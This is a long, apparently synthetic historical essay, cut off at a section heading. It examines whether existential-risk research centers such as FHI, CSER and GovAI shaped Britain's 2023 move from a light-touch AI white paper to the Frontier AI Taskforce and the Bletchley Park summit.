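# Existential-Risk Research and Britain's 2023 Turn to Frontier AI Safety

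## The events of 2023 and the research centers involved

In 2023 the British government changed its approach to the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In a white paper of 29 March, a formal statement of planned policy, it classed the danger that AI might destroy humanity as improbable. By early November it had committed £100 million to the new Frontier AI Taskforce and hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's agenda included loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or correct advanced AI systems, whether they handed control over or the systems took it.

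Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had studied existential risk from AI for years before ministers took it up. Whether they caused the government's turn to frontier AI safety is disputed, and much of the dispute comes from treating universities, charities, funders and a social movement as one group when they only overlapped.

### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A collapse from which civilization never recovers would count even if people survived, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world would not if societies later rebuilt. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper. In his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's longest-serving colleagues, grants that others had thought about extinction earlier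 but claims that the Oxford group was the first to study it systematically. One result he lists is an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humans, which three researchers derived from paleontological evidence. He takes it as a strong case that the larger danger comes from what people themselves do, which is why so much of this literature is about engineered pathogens and AI.

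Effective altruism is a movement, started in Oxford, that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were its central figures there. In an early paper, Ord compared health programs in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude, so a careless choice could forfeit 99% of the possible benefit. Many effective altruists apply the same reasoning to existential risk. They argue that if extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to set priorities by them. The movement gives AI risk high priority, but many of its members work on poverty or animal welfare, and a scholar can study extinction without joining it.

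### The three centers

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and began with a director and three salaried researchers. Its first patron was James Martin, whose Oxford school provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The early work leaned toward the ethics of human enhancement. The focus shifted to AI after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Larger grants came from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic.

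Much of the second grant stayed unspent. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg is blunter, recalling a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. Both accounts come from the institute's side. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, describes it as both influential and embattled. The freeze matters more than the closure for the events of 2023, because FHI had been losing researchers for three years when ministers changed course. Whatever influence it had probably came through older work and people who had already left.

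The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in AI companies, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director, and Sandberg describes CSER and FHI as sibling institutes. The South China Morning Post quoted Rees as saying that the main threats to human existence now come "from people, not from nature". CSER therefore studied AI alongside other dangers, such as man-made viruses. According to the entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's online forum, CSER had received over $200,000 by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up. In 2023, CSER responded publicly to the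 white paper.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to start a Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team. GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and counts that program as a predecessor. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg attributes the move to the faculty's restrictions. Dafoe was also moving to a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, and the university would not let him keep his Oxford post as well. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry, the new non-profit had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

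### The wider network

Around the centers stood several bodies that shared their concerns, and often their funders, but did a different job.

- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that former civil servants set up in 2020. It exists to advise government, and it measures itself by policy. A university center has to satisfy academics as well: FHI's early appointments went before panels that included outside faculty members.
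- Open Philanthropy is a funder, built on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid for work at FHI and GovAI, and also at the two American groups below. A common donor is evidence of common interests. It does not show that the recipients acted together.
- The Alignment Research Center is an American non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. In 2023 it also ran a project in model evaluation, which means testing a model for what it can do and how it behaves, including for dangerous capabilities.
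- The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, combines research with public advocacy. It organized the best-known warning of 2023, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

GovAI is hard to classify because its people and research agenda came out of FHI, but since 2021 it has had the legal form of the network. The distinction between the centers and the network still has practical consequences. The Center for AI Safety produced the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute, a separate charity, produced the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in large AI experiments. Neither was a publication of Oxford or Cambridge, so any influence the two letters had on ministers cannot simply be credited to the centers.

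### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The sequence ran over seven months.

- 29 March: the government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 13 April: Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warns in the *Financial Times* of a race toward "God-like AI".
- 24 April: the government commits an initial £100 million to its Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 24 May: Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
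- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety releases its extinction statement.
- 7 June: Sunak announces that Britain will host a global summit on AI safety.
- 18 June: the government names Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce.
- 7 September: the Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- September: the government sets out the summit's scope.
- 26 October: Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute to succeed the Taskforce. In the same week the government publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
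- 1–2 November: the summit meets at Bletchley Park.

The turn became visible late in this sequence. On 31 May, Hayward (2023) contrasted the extinction statement, which had more than 350 signatories, with a government he still found "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. The summit announcement came a week later.

How far the government moved depends on where it started, and here the usual summary needs a correction. Press accounts boiled the white paper's treatment of existential risk down to four words, "high impact, low probability". The wording in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is "high impact but low probability", and the sentence around it carries a commitment. Many AI risks fall between regulators, the government argued, so a central unit would monitor them, and its remit would include "existential risks posed by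 artificial general intelligence" and risks to biosecurity. (Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; the white paper's list of terms has no entry for it.)

Ministers had therefore put the subject on a watch list. In CSER's published response to the white paper, a researcher from a program CSER ran with a sister center in Cambridge quoted the line in full and called it "encouraging". But the line was the only mention of existential risk in the white paper's main text. The government gave no estimate or source for "low", and went straight on to explain that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

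The rest of the UK government's white paper took a different approach from the later Bletchley summit. It set five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors. It ruled out a new AI regulator and, at the start, new legislation. The government reasoned that a chatbot that summarizes an article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice, so rules would depend on how a system was used rather than on its technology. It judged that specific regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

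The summit focused on frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. The government singled out two kinds of danger from these models. One was misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm, for example through biological or cyber attacks, and the other was loss of control. Loss of control had earlier appeared as an example in a box on risk assessment, and it now made up half of the agenda for an international meeting.

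CLTR noted the shift as it was happening in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper consultation run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The submission remarked on how much had happened in AI since March and listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the developments. In its later response to the consultation, the UK government said it was the first in the world to publish a formal assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Ministers still proposed no AI law, so the shift affected what the government studied, funded and discussed with other countries, but hardly changed what companies had to do.

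### Four outcomes to explain

The change consisted of four decisions, and a cause that explains one may not explain the others. A startling new model could explain why ministers acted without explaining why they held a summit. An adviser who supplied a definition may have had no part in the decision to act.

1. The government acted at all. The plan in March was to monitor extreme risks from the center and wait for evidence. By the autumn the prime minister was leading the effort in person. What needs explaining is the urgency, since the risk was already on the government's list.

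2. It chose a taskforce and a summit. Other instruments were available, such as a licensing law or a new regulator. The Taskforce is also older than the turn. The government had announced it before the white paper, in a March review of foreign and security policy, and described it in the white paper as a way to build British capability in foundation models and harness their benefits. What changed was its purpose, from building to safety. The summit was new.

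3. It defined the subject as frontier models. In March ministers had wanted to regulate uses, and the most advanced models had no category of their own. There was one anticipation of the later approach. The UK government suggested in the white paper that it might track the computing power that goes into training large language models, perhaps with compulsory reporting above a certain size, and asked the public whether this was a good idea. That is a rule about models, whatever anyone uses them for.

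4. It named misuse and loss of control as the main risks. The white paper illustrated AI's dangers with hypothetical cases under six headings: human rights, safety, fairness, privacy, societal wellbeing and security. They ran from deepfake pornography to a biased credit-scoring tool. Misuse was already there, in the form of hackers with little skill who use language models to write phishing campaigns, so its promotion was a change of rank. Loss of control was not among the cases at all. Its nearest relative was the single clause on artificial general intelligence, and the distance from that clause to a place on an international agenda is the longest of any in the four outcomes.

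## What the centers told the government about AI before 2023

The UK government had written about the risk of artificial general intelligence before the white paper. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, using the language of alignment research. Three months earlier, researchers from FHI and CSER had helped CLTR write a report that urged ministers to include extreme risks in the coming strategy.

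The timing makes it plausible that the researchers influenced officials. How much that influence mattered depends on what the researchers had asked for and what officials did after writing the sentence.

### Parliament and Downing Street, 2016–2019

For most of the previous decade, British politicians treated AI as an ethical issue. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from inside GovAI, describes a House of Commons committee that worried in 2016 about biased systems and wanted more study before any regulation. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines but set it aside, writing that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

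The same peers, who thought that many fears about AI were out of proportion, suggested in a parliamentary report that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The report came out five years before the Bletchley Park summit.

The centers also wrote about dangers other than superintelligence. FHI and CSER researchers helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which the government would later call misuse. Officials could take up that subject more easily than the idea of a machine escaping its makers, because the state already had police and security agencies to stop people from doing harm.

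Prime Minister Boris Johnson raised the prospect of human extinction in a 2019 speech to the UN General Assembly, asking whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race. Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed immediately. The image came from film, and there is little sign that any research center influenced it.

### What the researchers asked for in 2021

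*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), published in June 2021, is the fullest statement of the centers' advice. It set out a costed plan for ministers to deal with "extreme risks", which included existential risks and lesser global catastrophes. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther concentrated on biosecurity and AI because they thought policymakers neglected both.

CLTR published the report, but it was only partly CLTR's work. Toby Ord was at FHI. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran CLTR and were also research affiliates of CSER. The AI chapter came from Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of GovAI (then still inside FHI) and Jade Leung, who worked for OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. Credit for the report is therefore shared among the centers, the wider network and an employee of an AI company.

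The AI chapter sorts the dangers into three kinds:

- Misuse, such as fake video for political disruption.
- Accidents, such as a self-driving car that fails to understand its surroundings.
- Structural risks, in which widespread use of AI changes the incentives and balance of power in a society, for example by causing mass unemployment or by concentrating power in a few companies and states.

The report then discusses human-level AI, citing a survey of scientists whose median guess for its arrival was 2040. It adds that such a system would be an extreme risk if its goals did not match people's, but does not explain how humans might lose control of it. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report, the institute named the misuse of AI as a key threat, along with disease warfare and laboratory leaks.

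Ord and colleagues rated the government's attention to AI "amber", meaning some policy focus but not much, and its attention to biosecurity somewhere between amber and red. They praised ministers for setting up an Office for AI and an advisory AI Council. But they complained that policymakers talked often about bias and transparency and spent very little on the full range of risks that worried AI safety researchers.

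The chapter makes five recommendations. Three of them, costing £2.3 million a year in total, would have paid for tracking progress in AI research, bringing specialists into Parliament and the civil service, and testing AI systems throughout their working lives. The other two were to keep AI out of nuclear command systems and to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons closer to that of other countries. According to the chapter, the Ministry of Defence's definition was so strict that no system then in development would meet it. The largest sum, £35 million a year, is in a separate chapter on research, for a pool of free computing power that safety researchers could share with other socially useful projects.

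None of the five proposals would have put new duties on the companies that build the most advanced models. The testing proposal comes closest to later policy, since it included staff who would attack systems to find their flaws, but it focused mainly on the government's own computers, above all in defence.

### The strategy's two promises

The sentence on non-aligned AI opens a short passage near the end of the strategy, late in the governance chapter. The passage then turns to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure. Ministers ended their list of ten actions on governance with two promises. The Office for AI would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety and risks, and the government would work with national security staff, defence staff and "leading researchers" to learn how to anticipate and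 prevent catastrophic risks.

The passage resembles the CLTR report in several places. Ministers promised to monitor AI progress in a more precise and timely way, which is close to the report's first recommendation. The assessment was to cover technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure, which is close to the report's requests for specialists and computing power.

That is suggestive, but almost any adviser would recommend monitoring and expertise, and the passage names no researcher or institution. The only outside body that the UK government credited with a key role in the strategy was the AI Council. The word "non-aligned" is a better clue because it shows that someone involved in the drafting knew the field, though that person could have picked it up from a book or an AI company.

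Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for FHI and CSER, responded with a joint statement. They were "delighted" by the strategy's promise to work with researchers on catastrophic risks and offered their help, but said the government "must now back up these commitments" with money in its next spending review.

In July 2022 the UK government published an action plan, also titled *National AI Strategy*, as the first update on what departments had done since September 2021. It has entries on the standards, assurance and transparency projects from the same list of ten actions, but none on artificial general intelligence, long-term safety or catastrophic risk. The table lists each request from 2021 beside the nearest promise and the nearest reported result.

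| Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | UK government, September 2021 | UK government, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Better assessment of extreme risks of all kinds, with a chief risk officer (£8.3 million a year) | Cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | No entry |
| Tracking of progress in AI research (£600,000 a year) | More precise and timely monitoring of AI progress | New data on the size of the British AI sector |
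| AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year) | Evaluation of technical expertise in government | No entry |
| Free computing power for safety research and other social purposes (£35 million a year) | Evaluation of research infrastructure | A review of the country's long-term computing needs |
| More research on AI safety | Support for safety through research on AI theory | An £8.5 million program on AI ethics and regulation |
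| No AI in nuclear command; a new definition of autonomous weapons | Details of how the armed forces would use AI | A defence AI strategy and a statement on safe and responsible use |

Proposals advanced when they also served another department or purpose. A computing review supported the aim of making Britain an "AI superpower", and the Ministry of Defence needed rules for AI regardless of any request from Oxford. The action plan mentions none of the proposals that only an extreme-risk researcher was likely to press for. A public progress report is an imperfect test, because officials may have assessed catastrophic risks in secret, and the plan also omits a promise about public-sector ethics guidance that had nothing to do with extinction. Still, it was the natural place to mention such an assessment, and ministers readily described their achievements elsewhere in it.

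The same month, the government also published a policy paper on regulating AI, the forerunner of the white paper. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government told regulators in that paper to act on high-risk concerns and leave aside "hypothetical or low risks". An official who followed that guidance would have had little reason to think about artificial general intelligence.

Ministers had also begun to sound less concerned. In 2021 they said they took the risk seriously and gave no estimate of its probability. In the March 2023 white paper they called it improbable.

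### Consultations and staff on loan

Much of the centers' other contact with the state concerned risk in general. In January 2021 the House of Lords' Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) heard evidence from Simon Beard of CSER. Its members included Martin Rees, CSER's co-founder, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary and a visiting researcher at CSER. The government later asked for views on a national resilience strategy, which was also supposed to review its approach to emerging technologies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded at length in *CSER Submission to CvE on UK National Resilience Strategy*, under headings such as investment, partnerships and local resilience, but none of the main headings is about AI.

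GovAI came late to policy advice. In its annual report for 2021, Garfinkel, then the acting director, listed dozens of publications, but only the AI chapter for CLTR had a title about British policy. A longer paper on policy levers dealt with the United States. Garfinkel described bridging the gap between research and policy as something to explore now that GovAI had left Oxford. In 2022, GovAI responded to three official consultations within a few months, two of them American and the third for the British computing review.

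The closest contact was through staff on loan to government. According to his GovAI staff profile, Markus Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, as a senior AI policy specialist and advised on Britain's approach to regulation. By his account, he and a colleague, Jonas Schuett, spent a few months in spring 2022 on loan to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, which was looking for rules that Britain could change after leaving the European Union. Anderljung regarded the loan as GovAI's contribution to the July policy paper.

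Anderljung's post in the Cabinet Office is the best case for influence from inside government, but its visible result was a paper that told regulators to leave hypothetical risks alone. He may have argued for something else and lost, or persuaded colleagues on smaller points, since the final text doesn't show advice that ministers rejected. Still, the paper shows that a post in the Cabinet Office was not enough to get extreme risks into policy in 2022.

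Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER who does not count himself an effective altruist, thinks that placements of this kind were deliberate. He said in 2023 that there had "definitely been a push" to move people from existential risk bodies straight into policymaking jobs, and that he had told colleagues of his reservations. He argued that people with such close ties to AI companies could not be trusted to be fair regulators. Leung's post at OpenAI and Allan Dafoe's move to DeepMind seem to be the kind of ties he meant.

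People also moved from government to the centers. Mercer had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office and Dannreuther a consultant in the Cabinet Office before they ran CLTR. Ord had advised the prime minister's office while an academic. These careers look like ordinary movement within a small policy world, and a push by the centers explains them less well than it explains Anderljung's loan.

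Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who worked with Ord and colleagues on the 2021 report, gave a less dramatic account. He said in 2023 that groups like his had petitioned the government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, and that he was not sure they had become any better at it. The documents mostly support his account, although Belfield is an effective altruist and had reason to play down his side's influence in a year when critics were alleging a takeover.

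The centers did get more than a few sentences from the government before 2023. In 2021 ministers promised specific work on long-term and catastrophic AI risk and gave the assessment to a named office, but they set no budget or deadline. Eighteen months after promising to assess the long-term risks of AI, ministers promised in the white paper to monitor them.

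## How AI progress and public warnings reached Downing Street in spring 2023

Sunak announced the AI safety summit on 7 June, ten weeks after the white paper. Since he had taken office, OpenAI had released two powerful new systems and there had been a series of public warnings, many from people who built AI or invested in it. The table lists each event with the government's next statement or decision.

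| Event | Who was behind it | The government's next step |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI | March 2023, over three months later: announces a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | 29 March, two weeks later: judges regulation of such models "premature" |
| Pause letter, late March | The Future of Life Institute, a charity in the wider network | 24 April, about four weeks later: commits £100 million to the Taskforce |
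| "God-like AI" essay, 13 April | Ian Hogarth, writing for himself | The following week: the Cabinet discusses AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, start of May | Hinton, an independent scientist once he resigned | 18 May, over two weeks later: Sunak promises "guardrails" |
| Meeting at No. 10, 24 May | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Same day: a joint statement that mentions "existential threats" |
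| Extinction statement, 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, in the wider network | 7 June, eight days later: announces the summit |

The time between events is only a rough guide to cause, because officials draft papers weeks ahead. They must have finished the white paper before the pause letter became news. Ministers' wording is better evidence, and it changed late. Until the last week of May, they talked about AI mainly in terms of growth and familiar harms.

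### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the case for a British model

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after Sunak became prime minister. By early 2023, according to Ritchie and colleagues, it had 100 million monthly active users. The AI Council, the government's outside advisers on AI, worried first about dependence on foreign companies. Its draft memo of December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), urged ministers to build "national and sovereign" capability in large language models, because American and Chinese firms were investing heavily and British start-ups and universities could not keep up.

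The council's members also thought that hostile states were probably already using language models for disinformation, and that within two to five years such states might use them to find and exploit software flaws in real time. They listed biased answers and false information as dangers too, but not a model escaping human control. The memo is a draft, so ministers may never have read this version, but they moved in the same direction when they announced the Taskforce in March, in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023). Tech Monitor reported that the first priority would be a mission "focused on advancing the UK's AI capability", and quoted an AI Council member who feared that Britain would lose out to the large technology companies and possibly China.

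OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak on the Taskforce and later helped to prepare the summit, told MPs a week after Bletchley that OpenAI had finished the model in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, largely in-house (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The public, and probably most ministers, therefore first saw it long after OpenAI had finished it. The government promised "careful attention" to models of this kind in the white paper but left them unregulated, so GPT-4 alone does not seem to have alarmed anyone in Downing Street in March.

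### The pause letter and Hogarth's essay

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter at almost the same time as the white paper. The signatories called on AI developers to stop training systems larger than GPT-4 for six months, and urged policymakers to create dedicated AI regulators, strict certification and rules on liability for harm. Ritchie and colleagues name the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Ian Hogarth and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER among those who signed. Ó hÉigeartaigh's signature connects the letter to CSER, but he was one of about a thousand signatories, and the institute ran the campaign.

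The Institute for Government later cited a news headline of 29 March, "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm". In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins used the letter to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation" by regulators.

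Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, thought that the letter woke the British up. Until then, he said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), everyone in Britain, in both Parliament and government, had been "asleep at the wheel". He had a competing law to defend, and the dates fit his claim poorly. The government's major AI announcement a month after the letter was mostly about economic growth, and Sunak did not put his name to the words "existential threats" until eight weeks after the letter.

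Hogarth's essay of 13 April reached a different audience, the readers of the *Financial Times*. He warned that a race to build artificial general intelligence could end in the destruction of humanity, but wrote that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". He belonged to neither the research centers nor the universities and wrote as an individual. He knew the industry he was criticizing from inside, as an investor in several AI companies, including Anthropic.

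The Cabinet discussed AI the following week. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers agreed that AI would be transformative, that they had to keep the public's confidence and that regulation should protect people without preventing innovation. Nothing in that summary echoes Hogarth's essay. The announcement, on 24 April, focused on growth. Sunak spoke of better-paid jobs. The government wanted "sovereign" capability and pilots in public services within six months, and it cited research suggesting that broad use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth.

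In the announcement, Britain was also to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", but "safety" there meant something close to reliability. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that safe systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt the technology.

The Taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, on the model of the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, so Sunak already had a funded body when his concerns changed. Clifford's part in designing it also mattered later. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, and he told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought he could bridge the gap.

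### Hinton's resignation and the promise of guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and said he partly regretted his life's work. Hinton is British, and in 2012 his team at the University of Toronto had produced the image-recognition system that led much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Bostrom and other philosophers at Oxford had argued for years that AI could be dangerous. But Hinton had helped found the technology and had just given up his job over it, which probably counted for more with politicians than another research paper.

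Sunak's next recorded remarks, on 18 May, were milder. He promised that "guardrails" would let people enjoy the benefits of AI while limiting the risks. According to LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), the risks in question were job losses and disinformation. Jobs were in the news because the telecoms company BT had said it would cut up to 55,000 posts by the end of the decade, partly through AI.

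### The meeting of 24 May

Six days later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the Cabinet Room. In a joint statement issued that day (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", the voluntary steps the companies were considering, and ways for countries to cooperate on safety.

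The joint statement gives no estimate of how likely the most extreme risks are, whereas the white paper had described them as "low probability". It also puts more emphasis on international leadership, with Sunak saying that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" on guardrails. Otherwise the policy had barely changed. Sunak defended the white paper's approach as deliberately agile, and the company heads agreed to help the Taskforce improve public services as well as study safety. The statement does not mention a summit or early access to models.

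Two days later, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. They talked about growth and Britain's ambition to be a science and technology superpower, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). The government had kept these older goals while taking up the risk of extinction.

### The extinction statement and Washington

Hinton and the three company heads who had just been to Downing Street were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May. The pause letter had asked for a halt, but the new statement only called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority", so a chief executive could endorse it and go on training larger models. The organizer came from the wider network, but the statement carried weight in the press because of the scientists and executives who signed it.

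Sunak responded that the government was looking very carefully at such risks. Yet the guests at a Downing Street roundtable that the government publicized on 2 June suggest that business as usual continued alongside the alarm. Chloe Smith, who was standing in as technology secretary, heard from 16 company representatives, including people from Palantir, Stability AI and Wayve, which makes self-driving software. The attendee list in the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators* includes Clifford and three government figures, but nobody from the centers or the wider network. Much of the discussion was about data, capital for small firms and proportionate rules, though Smith told the guests that the window for action was narrow and that Britain wanted a leading role in regulating AI worldwide.

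In early June, Clifford, the prime minister's adviser, told TalkTV that even the short-term risks of AI were "pretty scary", since people could already use it to create recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He also wanted rules to prevent systems so powerful that humans would struggle to control them. The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reports that he objected to headlines saying he had predicted mass deaths within two years. Clifford had thus already raised the two dangers that the summit would single out, misuse and loss of control, and he presented misuse as the more immediate.

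Sunak then flew to Washington for his first visit to the White House as prime minister and announced the summit on 7 June. Standing beside Joe Biden, he called the two countries "the world's foremost democratic AI powers" and said they had agreed to work together on AI safety. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that day that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action, and that his bid to make Britain the hub of global regulation had met with limited success. But Sunak later said that Biden had thought Britain a great place for the summit and had promised to send his vice president.

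On 12 June, at a technology conference in London, Sunak gave his reason for the change. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us", he said, about dangers including "the most extreme risks of all". He also announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), a small team in Downing Street was still working out what that phrase meant. The government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but they refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

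Sunak's language had shifted by 18 June, when he named Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he still began with economic growth but added that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to ensure that AI develops safely.

### Conflicting accounts of the decision

The people involved have since given conflicting accounts of the 24 May meeting. Two unnamed people with knowledge of it told TIME that it began with polite talk about the British economy, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. They said he asked why his visitors had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November and got each of them to agree to early access, according to the same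 account.

Sunak gave his own version in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft president Brad Smith. He said the company heads had come to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that he would have to deal with the new risks while in office. He said he thought about it overnight and told his team the next day that world leaders needed a dedicated forum on AI.

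Sunak credits the companies with raising the danger, while TIME's sources largely credit him. The joint statement's opening line describes the purpose of the meeting as safe and responsible AI, so the subject is unlikely to have surprised the visitors, though the bluntness of Sunak's question may have. His account is also convenient for him, because he now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he met the company once in office, as part of a roundtable, and found no suggestion that he had acted in the hope of a job.

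TIME's account also has a problem with dates. The declaration it describes can only be the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting. The company heads may have already signed it, since more than 350 names take time to collect, and Downing Street may have heard about it. Or the sources, speaking long afterwards, may have confused the meeting with a later conversation. Either way, the government published the phrase "existential threats" before the statement became public, so the statement's publicity cannot explain the phrase, though it could still have hastened the summit.

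Sources give three accounts of the summit's origin. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 news report, write that the company heads argued for Britain to lead a summit. Sunak says he had the idea himself the following day. TIME implies that Britain was already planning it.

The public record better supports a decision made between 24 May and 7 June than a plan that already existed. Sunak recalls that officials were nervous about organizing a global summit in six months on a subject that had never had one, which would be odd if they were already working on it. When the government later appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, to prepare the event, the journalist Michael Edgar still reported only that it would take place in the autumn. TIME's November date looks like it was added with hindsight. These accounts cannot establish whether the company heads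 or Sunak first used the word "summit", and he may have adopted their suggestion without remembering that it was theirs.

Clifford has attributed Sunak's decision more to the technology than to any one conversation. He told MPs that Sunak decided in the summer because existing systems had surprised their own creators and far bigger ones were coming. He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that the models due in 2024 would have 10 to 100 times that investment, and that nobody could say in advance what they would be able to do. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that time to act was limited and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it.

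Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters before the summit that Sunak had chosen existential risk as its subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. White and Clifford could both be right, since Clifford was explaining the summit's timing.

Clifford also told ChinaTalk that having DeepMind in London had been "very significant", partly because it gave politicians access to Hassabis. He said strong universities also helped a lot, although academia mattered less in AI than in earlier scientific breakthroughs. He was talking about the people who build AI and did not mention the researchers who study its risks.

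## The Frontier AI Taskforce: its purpose, advisers, staff and partners

When Sunak became worried about AI, he already had a Taskforce with £100 million and no chair. Between April and September 2023, he changed its purpose from building British AI to testing other developers' models for dangerous capabilities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, published the names of many of the people and organizations he brought in, and most of them did not come from the existential-risk research centers.

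### From building models to testing them

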